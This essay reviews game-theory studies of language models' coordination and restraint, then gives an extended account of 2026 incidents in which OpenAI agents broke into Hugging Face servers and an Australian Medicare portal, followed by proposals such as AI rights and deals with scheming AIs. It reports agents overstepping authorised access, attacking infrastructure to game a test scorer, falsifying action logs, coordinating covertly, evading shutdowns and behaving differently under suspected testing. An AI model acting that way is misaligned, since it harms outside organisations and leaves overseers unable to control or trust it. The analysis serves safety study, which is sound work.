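When a model crossed a threshold in the nuclear crisis games, it might not have identified the threshold as a limit, or it might have identified it and judged that crossing was advantageous. Simpler games can distinguish between these possibilities. Some test whether players who cannot communicate choose the same answer, as in Schelling's questionnaires. Others test whether players keep cooperating when they expect to meet again.

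### Matching answers without communicating

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put 12 open questions to 301 people in the United States and to 16 language models. The questions asked for things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. One group of people could give any valid answer. A second group could win a dollar by giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and a third by giving a different one. The models received matching instructions, with another language model as the partner, and answered each version of each question 50 times.

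The table gives the chance that two players chose the same answer.

| | Any valid answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Models therefore match each other much more easily than people do, even when different companies built them. Part of the reason is that copies of a model tend to give the same answer even when they aren't trying to match. Copies of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, agreed 92% of the time when trying to match and 93% when trying to differ. But most models adjusted to the task. They chose the number 1 in about 6% of answers when they could name any positive number, and in 79% when they had to match a partner.

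Models that often agree with each other may still disagree with people. Suppose that, when asked to name a city, half of all people say Paris and the rest give such varied answers that they almost never match. Two people then match about a quarter of the time. A model that always says Paris matches a person half the time, which is more often than another person would. A model that always says Tokyo hardly ever matches a person, even though it matches its own copies every time.

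If *p* is the share of people who give a certain answer and *q* is the share of a model's responses that give it, the chance that a person and the model match is the sum of *pq* over all answers. This chance cannot exceed the square root of the product of the rate at which two people match and the rate at which two of the model's responses match. With rates of 31% and 72%, a person and the model could match at most about 47% of the time, and possibly far less often.

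Ballestero and colleagues also told the models that their partner was "another person". The models' written reasoning changed, but copies of a model agreed with each other only about one percentage point more often, which could easily be chance. This does not show whether the models adapted to people, because copies that all switched to a more human answer would still agree with each other.

### Where people and models differ

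Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, compared models with people more directly, using 28 multiple-choice questions that other researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In the main comparison, seven models from three developers did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people matched each other clearly more often on the Nottingham ones.

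Some of the differences are easy to understand:

- Offered five times of the week, people who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night. The models split between two answers.
- Offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida by a large margin. The models usually chose whichever place came first in the list.
- Offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize, people chose money and matched 87% of the time. The models most often chose chocolate and matched 54% of the time.

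When Aharon and colleagues told the models to choose the option most unlike the others, the models chose Ontario (the only Canadian option) and the prize of nothing. Both are good focal points, but people had not used them.

The researchers then told the models that they came from Nottingham and had a human partner from the same city. The models chose Saturday night almost every time, so they had evidently learned the convention but had not been using it. The same prompt did not lead them to choose Florida. The prompt could also make a model overthink. People guessing a partner's choice from 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000 mostly picked 2000. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, with its reasoning set to high, often picked 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the football league.

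Aharon and colleagues also mixed people's answers with GPT-oss-120B's and measured how often two answers drawn from the mixture matched. Their index is the match rate multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores 1. On the Nottingham questions, people alone averaged 2.18, and adding the model's answers lowered the average to 1.31.

If the mixture was half human and half model, a quarter of the pairs were two people, a quarter were two model answers, and half were one of each. The index for the mixture is then

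¼ × (two people) + ¼ × (two model answers) + ½ × (one of each).

The model's score with itself cannot be below 1, so the score for a person paired with the model was at most about 1.03. This means they matched about as often as they would have if one of them had chosen at random, or less often.

This is partly because the model had instructions to match another language model. When the researchers gave it a human partner from Nottingham, the mixture scored 0.49 below people alone. By the same calculation, the score for a person and the model was then at most 1.79, still below the 2.18 that people scored with each other.

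A group of AIs could therefore settle on a limit that people did not recognise and could break without knowing. But the similarity between copies would help an AI control its own side.

The results were better in a game that resembles Schelling's map game. Two players sit at different points on a grid with several disks of different values. Without communicating, each assigns every disk to one player or the other. If they agree on a disk, the player they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, each loses a fifth of it. Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss-120B with the recorded choices of students. The model and a person together earned about 61 points, compared with 51 for two people. If both players claimed every disk, they would lose about 42 points between them.

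The model played much like a simple strategy that gives each disk to the nearer player. People and models may therefore find it easier to share a line based on physical position than one based on what people enjoy or remember, but computer networks offer few position-based lines.

### Conventions that take time to form

Players who fail to coordinate at first may do better if they can try again. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models repeatedly tried to choose the same word. They succeeded on the first try in 63% of 264 games, and eventually in 99.6%.

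People and models seem to learn from each other more slowly. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had paired players take turns describing ambiguous figures so that their partner could pick the right one from a grid. Each pair played 50 rounds and was told after each one whether it had succeeded. Pairs of people improved from 81% accuracy to 93%, and pairs of GPT-5 copies from 56% to 99%. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%.

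People tended to describe a figure by what it resembled, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 relied much more on geometry. GPT-5 was more likely to reuse wording that had just worked when its partner was another copy of itself, but it showed no clear tendency to do so with a person. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use short comparisons, as people do. Its accuracy with human partners improved a little but stayed well below that of human pairs. The players in these experiments wanted the same thing, could talk, and had immediate feedback. Opponents working out a limit through their actions would have none of these advantages.

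A side that keeps changing its behaviour gives the other little chance to learn its limits. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) found that people in a repeated group game adapted and then settled into stable behaviour, whereas models switched too often and frequently failed to improve.

### Taking turns and forgiving

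*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and four other models on 144 kinds of two-player game, including games in which the players' interests partly conflict. Each game lasted ten rounds. GPT-4 earned 99% of its highest possible score in games where both players' best outcomes coincided, and 87% in the family that includes the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray. It earned 80% in games where both players gained by choosing the same option but preferred different options.

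In one such game, the players got 10 and 7 points if they both chose the first player's favourite, 7 and 10 if they both chose the second's, and nothing if their choices differed. People often solve this by taking turns. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 earned 50 points and the program earned 35. Taking turns would have given each of them 85.

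GPT-4 correctly predicted its partner's next move from the fifth round onwards when asked to, but it did not act on the prediction. It began to take turns only when prompted to predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

GPT-4 was also unforgiving in the prisoner's dilemma. It never cooperated again with a partner that betrayed it once and then cooperated in every later round. Standard theory recommends constant betrayal when the last round is known, as it was in this game, so GPT-4's refusal was not irrational. It became more forgiving when told that the other player could make mistakes.

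Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4 without telling them whether their partner was human. For about half of them, GPT-4 predicted the person's move before choosing its own. This version matched people's choices more often in the turn-taking game, and people scored higher with it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two sides cooperated slightly more often, but people's scores did not clearly change. A small change in instructions can therefore make a model a better partner, at least when both sides gain from coordinating.

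### Cooperation when the game may end

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions and explained each one in writing. Most tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten simple strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. After each of five phases, strategies that scored well gained copies and weak ones lost them.

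The payoffs were the same as in the poison gas example (T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1), with betrayal in place of gas. A match could end after any round, and the models were given the probability of this. The chance of another round corresponds to *w*, so cooperation against permanent retaliation is again worthwhile only when that chance is at least one half.

| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
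|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% |
| 75% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts and almost stopped cooperating once the chance fell below one half. GPT-4o-mini cooperated even more. In that last tournament, Gemini grew from 2 players to 16, and competition had eliminated GPT-4o-mini by the third phase, although the more cooperative model would have been safer for people to face.

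A final tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. After a partner exploited it, Claude cooperated again in the next round 63% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Gemini. After the players betrayed each other, the rates were 40% for Claude, 16% for GPT-4o-mini and 15% for Gemini.

Forgiveness can preserve a limit after an accidental violation, but it also weakens the threat of retaliation. If these rates stayed the same against a player that always betrayed, that player would average about 3.1 points a round in a long match against Claude, 1.9 against GPT-4o-mini and 1.6 against Gemini. Steady cooperation earns 3, so constant betrayal would earn more than cooperation only against Claude.

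Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models were reasoning about the future, not just repeating what they had read about a famous game. Gemini mentioned how long the match might last in 94% of its explanations, and the OpenAI models did so in 76% of theirs. The change in Gemini's play is stronger evidence than its explanations, but the researchers ran each tournament only once, and these models are now several generations old.

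Models may also respond more to how a game is described than to its incentives. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports that people and models both cooperate more when a game has no fixed end, and that the effect is stronger in models. The models cooperated more even when the chance of another round was zero, which means the game was played only once.

Models from the same company also differ in how they respond to the prospect of future play. GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round, or when Akata and colleagues varied the chance that the game would continue. But GPT-5.2 escalated much further in nuclear crisis games with deadlines than in those without. People therefore could not safely assume that a new model would observe a limit just because its predecessor did.

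### Knowing a line and keeping it

Success in matching games is evidence that an AI can recognise a limit, but hardly any evidence that it would respect one in a conflict. In a matching game, a player who knows the convention has every reason to follow it, because nothing else earns a reward. In a conflict, crossing a limit may bring an advantage. An AI that knew exactly where people expected it to stop could use that knowledge to keep the limit, or to attack where they were least prepared.

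Even a modest reward can lead a model to break a convention it has recognised. GPT-4 correctly predicted its partner's turns but kept choosing its own favourite option, which left both players worse off. The models in the nuclear crisis games likewise recognised the nuclear threshold but usually crossed it.

The prisoner's dilemma is closer to a real conflict because a player gains by betraying the other. But each player could see every betrayal, and no betrayal left the victim too weak to retaliate in the next round. Gemini's cooperation when another round was 90% likely is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if one attack could disable the other side.

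A better test would combine the two kinds of game. Researchers could first find a line that people and a model both chose without communicating, such as the river on Schelling's map. They could then gradually raise the reward for crossing it, make some crossings hard to detect, and let a successful crossing weaken the other player. If the model kept to the line only while the reward for crossing was small, its restraint would depend on the payoffs. If it held back even when it could cross unseen and gain a lasting advantage, that would be much better evidence that people could rely on its restraint.

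## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers while working on tasks for OpenAI. An agent is a language model that can act over many steps, for example by running programs or searching the web. The break-ins are better evidence than the games of whether the lines people draw for AI work as thresholds, because the limits the agents crossed were real, crossing them seemed to offer a reward, and people were slow to notice. However, the break-ins were not wars, since the agents had no quarrel with the organisations, demanded nothing and did not bargain with anyone.

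### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. In each task, an agent had to break into a practice target through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

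The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the evaluation group METR. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

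The agents seem to have wanted a passing score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Within hours the agents could produce the right answers by cheating, but they thought an automated scorer would also check how they had found the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in this. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

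The instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any flaw other than the specified one. The agents believed this, but they tried to defeat the check instead of following the rule. An agent with an impossible task expected to fail whether it obeyed or was caught by the scorer. In the repeated game used to model poison gas, this makes the payoff under punishment (P) equal to the payoff for mutual restraint (R). Punishment then leaves a violator no worse off than restraint would, so restraint is not worthwhile however much the agent values future payoffs.

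The three researchers who investigated spent six days at OpenAI and covered only the period up to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They warn that it may have described the agents too charitably, so the findings about motives are less certain than the number of agents involved.

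### Whether the agents saw the line

The agents' written reasoning shows that many of them recognised the limit. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that thought the attack was part of its task, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the shared message board at the time joined in. As in the nuclear crisis games, agents crossed a limit they had recognised.

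A few agents did stop. One called the activity malicious and refused to take part, and OpenAI describes others that left for similar reasons. Another agent kept using the access it had wrongly obtained but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines.

The agents also kept one limit that nobody had set for them. One agent considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the others to consent or object. Another objected because it saw the email as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected appears to be the one that had found Hugging Face login credentials for the group, so it was apparently willing to attack a company's servers but not to mislead a researcher by email. This is one exchange among thousands, but it fits the earlier concern that an AI may have thresholds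 of its own where people would not look for them.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian government health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The whole episode therefore cannot be blamed on a test that told agents to hack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events in Australia from documents that the government released in November. The harm appears to have been small. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

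In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed other cases, in which two outside testers had seen its models go beyond the boundaries of their tests.

### How long the crossings stayed hidden

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, two days after they first got into its servers, and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that Hugging Face could tell the attacker was an autonomous AI agent but not whose it was. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity on its network.

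OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led security staff to a test in which agents were doing much the same, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI now believes that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The estimate may be right, but the company made it after it knew what to look for.

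The Medicare breach took much longer to become known. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed an inbox for public reports of security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, first saw the message the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. If the agent had been weighing the risk of detection, as in the detection condition for cyber conflict, it would have had little reason to expect any consequence.

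No agent made up for these delays by telling a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. One agent thought reporting was not its task, and another saw no one to report to.

The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions, and at least 96 transcripts contain false entries. The ones the researchers noticed were all small, obvious tests meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. But an agent that could falsify records well would make its crossings much harder to see, whoever it meant to deceive.

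### Replies the agents could not learn from

In early July, before the attack, OpenAI had shut down the agents' first message board and tightened their access. Agents had a new board running within days, and Fortune (2026) described them as persistent. But the agent that set up the main July board was a new copy that had started after the shutdown and did not know about any earlier board, so it could not have learned anything from OpenAI's response.

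OpenAI says it trained the research model while agents could use the earlier board and reach the internet. The training also rewarded some elaborate forms of cheating, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to try similar methods in the test. Successful violations had therefore shaped the model, but the company's countermeasures had not.

Hugging Face's lockout was a reply that reached the agents still running, but some misread it. One found that its access no longer worked, assumed the service was overloaded or under maintenance, and decided to wait. A reply in kind is meant to show the violator which limit still holds, but this agent did not realise that anyone had responded.

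Agents had also turned a German wiki into a message board, and there they did understand. Fortune (2026) reported in September that when moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent left the others a way to carry on. The activity stopped only after visitors apparently linked to OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers who studied it infer that the company then shut the agents down.

### Agents without a future

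Each of these agents ran for hours or days and then ended, so few would still have been running when a later punishment came. Most of the leading agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why.

The agents had something like reputations among themselves. They used consistent names, apologised for false alarms and reminded each other of promises. After a case of mistaken identity, some began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. Agents nearing the end of their run passed their notes to successors. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal system. An agent's actions could therefore benefit later agents long after anyone could hold it accountable.

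The threat of being shut down would probably not have deterred many of them either. Some agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. In the published examples, most of these volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they had not earned, which left people with little leverage over them. One that still had a large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

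No agent could have committed the others to a limit. The agents developed signals for asking others to wait or to object, and often obeyed them. But one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, and another complained that a group had ignored its requests to pause. OpenAI describes a case in which one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then took another agent's "GO" message, posted with a six-minute deadline, as permission. Even if people had found the most influential agent and persuaded it to stop, hundreds of others might have continued.

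### Who answered for them

People therefore directed their responses at OpenAI. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew who was behind it, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). His government set up a taskforce and plans an AI safety law for 2027.

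The Record reported that when OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint, and that the attack was likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards.

OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It paused some training, and as of late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also began requiring monitors to read the reasoning of any agent in training or testing whose model could use tools and was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

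Lawsuits and regulators can influence a company because it has money, a reputation and a future to lose. If the company lost control of its AI, a court could still punish the company, but that would not restrain the AI.

OpenAI is also changing what it rewards in training so that models stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken. This retraining changes what later models are inclined to do, so it does not depend on any one agent surviving to remember a punishment. It is not retaliation in kind, and no government at war could do anything like it to an enemy.

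### What a test can show

Companies can test how often a newer model crosses such lines, but even a low rate may be too high when many agents have the same incentive, because one violation can spread. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents followed within hours of one agent's discovery.

A low rate in a test may also mean that the model suspected it was being tested. Some models mention this suspicion in their written reasoning, and their restraint may not hold once they think the situation is real.

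Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *s* of cases and never crosses the line when it does. If testers see it cross in a share *v* of all cases, it must be crossing in a share

***v* / (1 − *s*)**

of the cases where it suspects nothing. As an invented example, if *v* is 3% and *s* is 50%, this is 6%. If *s* is 95%, it is 60%. A model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it or act on it, so 60% is the worst case that a score of 3% could conceal if the model were that suspicious. As with China's hidden army in 1950, the absence of visible danger would then be weak evidence of safety.

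However, agents that know they are being tested do not always show restraint. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and broke in to pass it.

An AI agent's behavior can depend as much on its setting as on the model. After the attack, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into the surrounding systems during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. People who saw the model in only one of these settings could badly misjudge how it would behave in the other.

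## Proposals for making restraint possible

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had little to lose, seldom ran long enough for anyone to punish them, and could not enforce limits on one another. Several writers have proposed ways to change these conditions before people come into conflict with a more powerful AI. Some would set new limits or slow the growth of AI. Others would give AI systems something to lose, pay them to cooperate, or use software to make promises believable.

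### New lines and slower growth

Goldstein thinks the usual limits on war have no AI counterparts, so several of his remedies would create some. Developers could keep civilian AI systems clearly separate from military ones. Both sides would then have non-combatants that the other could recognise and avoid attacking, and each could respond in kind to the other's conduct. But an AI can change roles much faster than a person can. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had started out on civilian research. Someone could also copy a civilian system onto a military network without the other side noticing.

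People could also give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica. Its coast would be as obvious a boundary as the river on Schelling's map, and the hardware inside it would give the AIs something to lose. Goldstein hopes that a war would then be over the border and less likely to become total. This works only if the AIs keep most of what they value there. An AI with copies elsewhere could fight from outside and lose little when people attacked its territory. But if it moved everything there, the two sides would no longer share infrastructure and would lose that reason for restraint.

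Goldstein takes another idea from a 1955 article by the physicist Leo Szilard. People could publish "price lists" that told AIs in advance what they would lose for each kind of attack. A list might match a certain city with a certain computing cluster. If an AI destroyed the city and people then destroyed the cluster, the AI would know what people were retaliating for and that the retaliation was complete.

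The list would deter an AI only while the penalties were high enough. Suppose the AI values destroying the city at 5 and keeping its cluster at 8. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of retaliation against the cluster is above 5/8, or about 63%. If it later has so many clusters that it values this one at only 4, even certain retaliation will not deter it. The published penalty could then look like permission to destroy the city and accept the loss of the cluster.

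Goldstein proposes to slow shifts in power by capping the growth of AI capabilities and limiting the use of AI to improve AI. Both sides could then expect to keep dealing with each other and would have time to adjust their bargains. But competing companies and governments would all have to observe the cap, and one that broke it secretly could gain a large lead. Restraint among them would therefore need most of the same conditions as restraint in war.

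Some of Goldstein's other suggestions would make restraint harder. He proposes making an AI revolt less likely by building AIs that think in very different ways, so that they struggle to act together. He cites Schelling's example of a mob of twenty that cannot overpower a man with six bullets unless its members coordinate. But AIs that cannot coordinate an attack may not be able to coordinate a ceasefire either. The proposal might therefore make wars rarer but harder to end.

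### Contracts and property

Trade could give humans and AIs a lasting interest in limiting conflict. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that the law should let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can.

Under present law, an AI is its owner's property. The owner can delete or retrain it at any time, and has a reason to do so whenever a replacement would serve the owner's goals better. The owner gets the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will fight back. Salib and Goldstein model this situation as a game with one round, in which humanity and an AI each either ignore or attack the other:

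| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans ignore** | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AI 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | Humans 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

In Salib and Goldstein's game, a human attack could mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. An AI attack is anything that stops people from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein assume that each side would try to disable the other permanently, because a weakened opponent could recover and strike back. Limited war is therefore not an option.

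Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so mutual attack is the only stable outcome. In Goldstein's earlier game about limited and total war, a side confident of the other's restraint would also hold back, but here it would attack. Threats of punishment do little to deter the AI, because it already expects people to delete it.

A right not to be deleted might help, but not reliably. Suppose the law lets people exploit an AI as long as they leave it a certain minimum. The AI will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it would get from mutual attack, and people will prefer this arrangement only if they keep more than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring the AI. Both conditions can hold only if people would get more than 4,000 by attacking an AI that did not resist. If they would get 5,000, for example, the AI could keep 1,500 and people 3,500. Even then, people would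 have to keep exploiting the AI to stay safe, because if they ignored it, it would do better by attacking.

Contracts can leave both sides better off. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people might give an AI computing power in return for a vaccine. A court can enforce an agreement of that size by awarding damages, but if an AI broke a promise not to destroy humanity, no court would be left to hear the case. Peace therefore has to depend on many small trades. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than the gain from a successful attack.

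Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if future gains lose value fast enough, no number of trades is sufficient. Let *g* be the gain from trade in each period, with T (here 5,000) and *w* as in the earlier repeated games. Endless trade is worth *g* / (1 − *w*), so it is at least as good as an attack only when

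***w* ≥ 1 − *g* / T.**

The volume of trade matters as much as patience. With one trade per period, *w* must be at least 0.9994. At 0.999, trading forever is worth only 3,000. But if the two sides make a thousand trades a day, *g* is 3,000 a day and a daily *w* of 0.4 is enough.

The model also gives an attacker a total of 5,000, no matter how much it has already earned from trade. If an attacker could keep its earlier earnings, only future trade would give it a reason to hold back. An AI that had traded peacefully for years might then attack once it expected to need people less.

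Even when peaceful trade is worth more than an attack, each side must expect the other to keep the peace. If trade is worth 5,001, a side should hold back only if it is about 99.9% sure that the other will. At 6,000 the required confidence falls to 50%, and at 10,000 to about 17%. To build this confidence, Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights before AIs become dangerous. People would show that they meant to cooperate by giving up value they could have taken from a weak AI.

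The argument depends on people still having something to sell. Like Thompson, Salib and Goldstein think they might, even if AIs were better at everything. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still saves money by paying an accountant $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost work. An AI might likewise pay people to maintain its servers. But if it were short of energy, or something else that people need to live, it might gain more by taking their share.

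Property would also make it easier to penalize AIs in proportion to their violations. Courts could fine an AI or bar it from certain kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. AIs would also have to report how they used their computing power, which would make violations easier to detect. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves.

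Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and would gain nothing from trade. They think that if the first AI considered for rights is this strong, granting or withholding rights will make no difference. A less powerful AI with rights could use its earnings to become this strong, but they reply that it would attack anyway without rights, so at worst the rights delay the conflict. That reply assumes that the one-round game describes the situation accurately. If people could have kept control of the AI without granting it rights, its earnings might create a danger that would not otherwise have existed.

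### Deals with individual systems

A company could try to bargain with a particular AI much sooner than a legislature could rewrite property law. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, published in 2025, proposes such deals with AIs that secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future.

Such an AI can expect a stronger model to replace it. It could help that model take power, but the successor might have different goals and no reason to reward it. The AI also cannot negotiate with a successor that does not exist yet, while people can make it an offer now.

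The company would ask the AI to:

- demonstrate how its goals differ from what its developers want
- stop sabotaging safety research
- report security flaws, along with any secret signals that its copies use to coordinate.

In return, the company would pay into a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The AI and the trustees could spend the money on anything harmless, such as a cause the AI favoured or computing power for it to think about its own values. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its promises. The company would also train the AI on documents about the deal, so that it would know about the deal in other conversations.

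The deal would give the AI a continuing interest in a future where people were still in control. How much people would have to offer would depend on how likely the AI thought they were to keep their promise. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of gaining all the resources in dispute, and values resources in proportion to their amount. If it is certain that people will keep their promise, it should accept any offer above 1% of those resources. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that they will, it should accept only offers above 5%. Redwood Research warns that an implausibly generous offer may make the AI suspicious.

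An AI would have good reasons to distrust an offer. Developers control most of what it sees and often lie to it in tests, so a real offer could look just like a fake one. By default, the AI would also forget the negotiation, while people would remember anything it had revealed. Because it is not a legal person, it could not sue a company that refused to pay. The foundation partly addresses this, since the AI would have to trust the trustees more than the company.

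Lukas Finnveden, in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, proposes that companies adopt a policy stating when they intend to tell AIs the truth, so that people can negotiate credibly with AIs. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* builds on this idea. Redwood Research suggests that companies could promise not to lie in any prompt containing a special marker that only they can produce.

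An honesty policy can still allow tests that use false information. *Being honest with AIs* suggests telling a model that some of what it has learned about certain topics is false, without saying which parts. Finnveden thinks this would preserve most of the value of the false information without deceiving the model. But a model that suspected its developers of inventing an offer could also suspect them of inventing the honesty policy. The policy would become more believable if companies publicly kept to it for years, even when doing so put them at a disadvantage.

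*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that people also have reason to doubt the AI. It may be years before they can check whether it has stopped sabotaging their work, so its promise to stop is worth less to them. A company may also lack the authority to promise an AI any share of the distant future. And if AI improves quickly, there may be only a short period when people need a deal to control a system and can still offer enough to satisfy it. The paper therefore favours bargains that both sides can complete and check soon, such as a payment for clear evidence of misalignment.

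In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

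Storing a retired AI's weights costs little, so a company that keeps a promise to do so gives only weak evidence that it would honour an expensive promise. An AI with goals in the outside world would also gain little from being stored. But if people deleted the AI, they could not pay it later or use better tools to check whether it had kept a deal. Redwood Research wants the foundation to ensure that people keep each AI's weights, along with records of its important conversations and actions.

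### Promises written in software

Some AIs might be able to prove that they would keep a promise. In Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, two AIs each commit to a program that determines what they will demand and what they will do if bargaining fails. Bargaining begins once each knows which program the other has chosen. What a program does can depend on the other program. For example, it might demand everything if it could prove the other side would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half.

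Programs like these could solve Salib and Goldstein's one-round game, though DiGiovanni does not apply his model to it. Suppose each side's program holds back if the other side has the same program, and attacks otherwise. Both sides then get 3,000. A side that switched to an aggressive program would get no more than 1,000, because the other side's program would attack too. Restraint would be stable without trade or later punishment, as long as each side could read the other's program and neither could change its own afterwards.

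Humans cannot make this kind of promise directly, because a government has no code for an AI to inspect and its decisions can be reversed by a later government. People could let software carry out part of a bargain, such as releasing computing power each day unless monitors reported a violation. But the AI would know that people could switch the software off.

One believable promise might be enough to make restraint possible. If an AI could prove that it would copy whatever people did, people would face a payoff of 3,000 for holding back and 1,000 for attacking. But the AI would have to notice an attack and survive long enough to respond, and an instant off-switch would prevent that. Making the promise believable could therefore require people to give up some control.

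The same ability would make threats believable. In Goldstein's example of a war with even odds that would destroy 20% of the resources, humans can expect 40% from fighting. If an AI could prove that it would fight unless it got 59%, humans should accept the remaining 41%. They would have no equally convincing way to insist on half. In DiGiovanni's model, a party can protect itself by refusing to learn about the other's commitments until it is ready to make its own. This is risky because the other party may do the same, and the two may then commit to incompatible demands. DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and leaves out the choices of human developers, so the model doesn't show how people would do against such an AI.

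### Does recognising an AI's interests make it harder to control?

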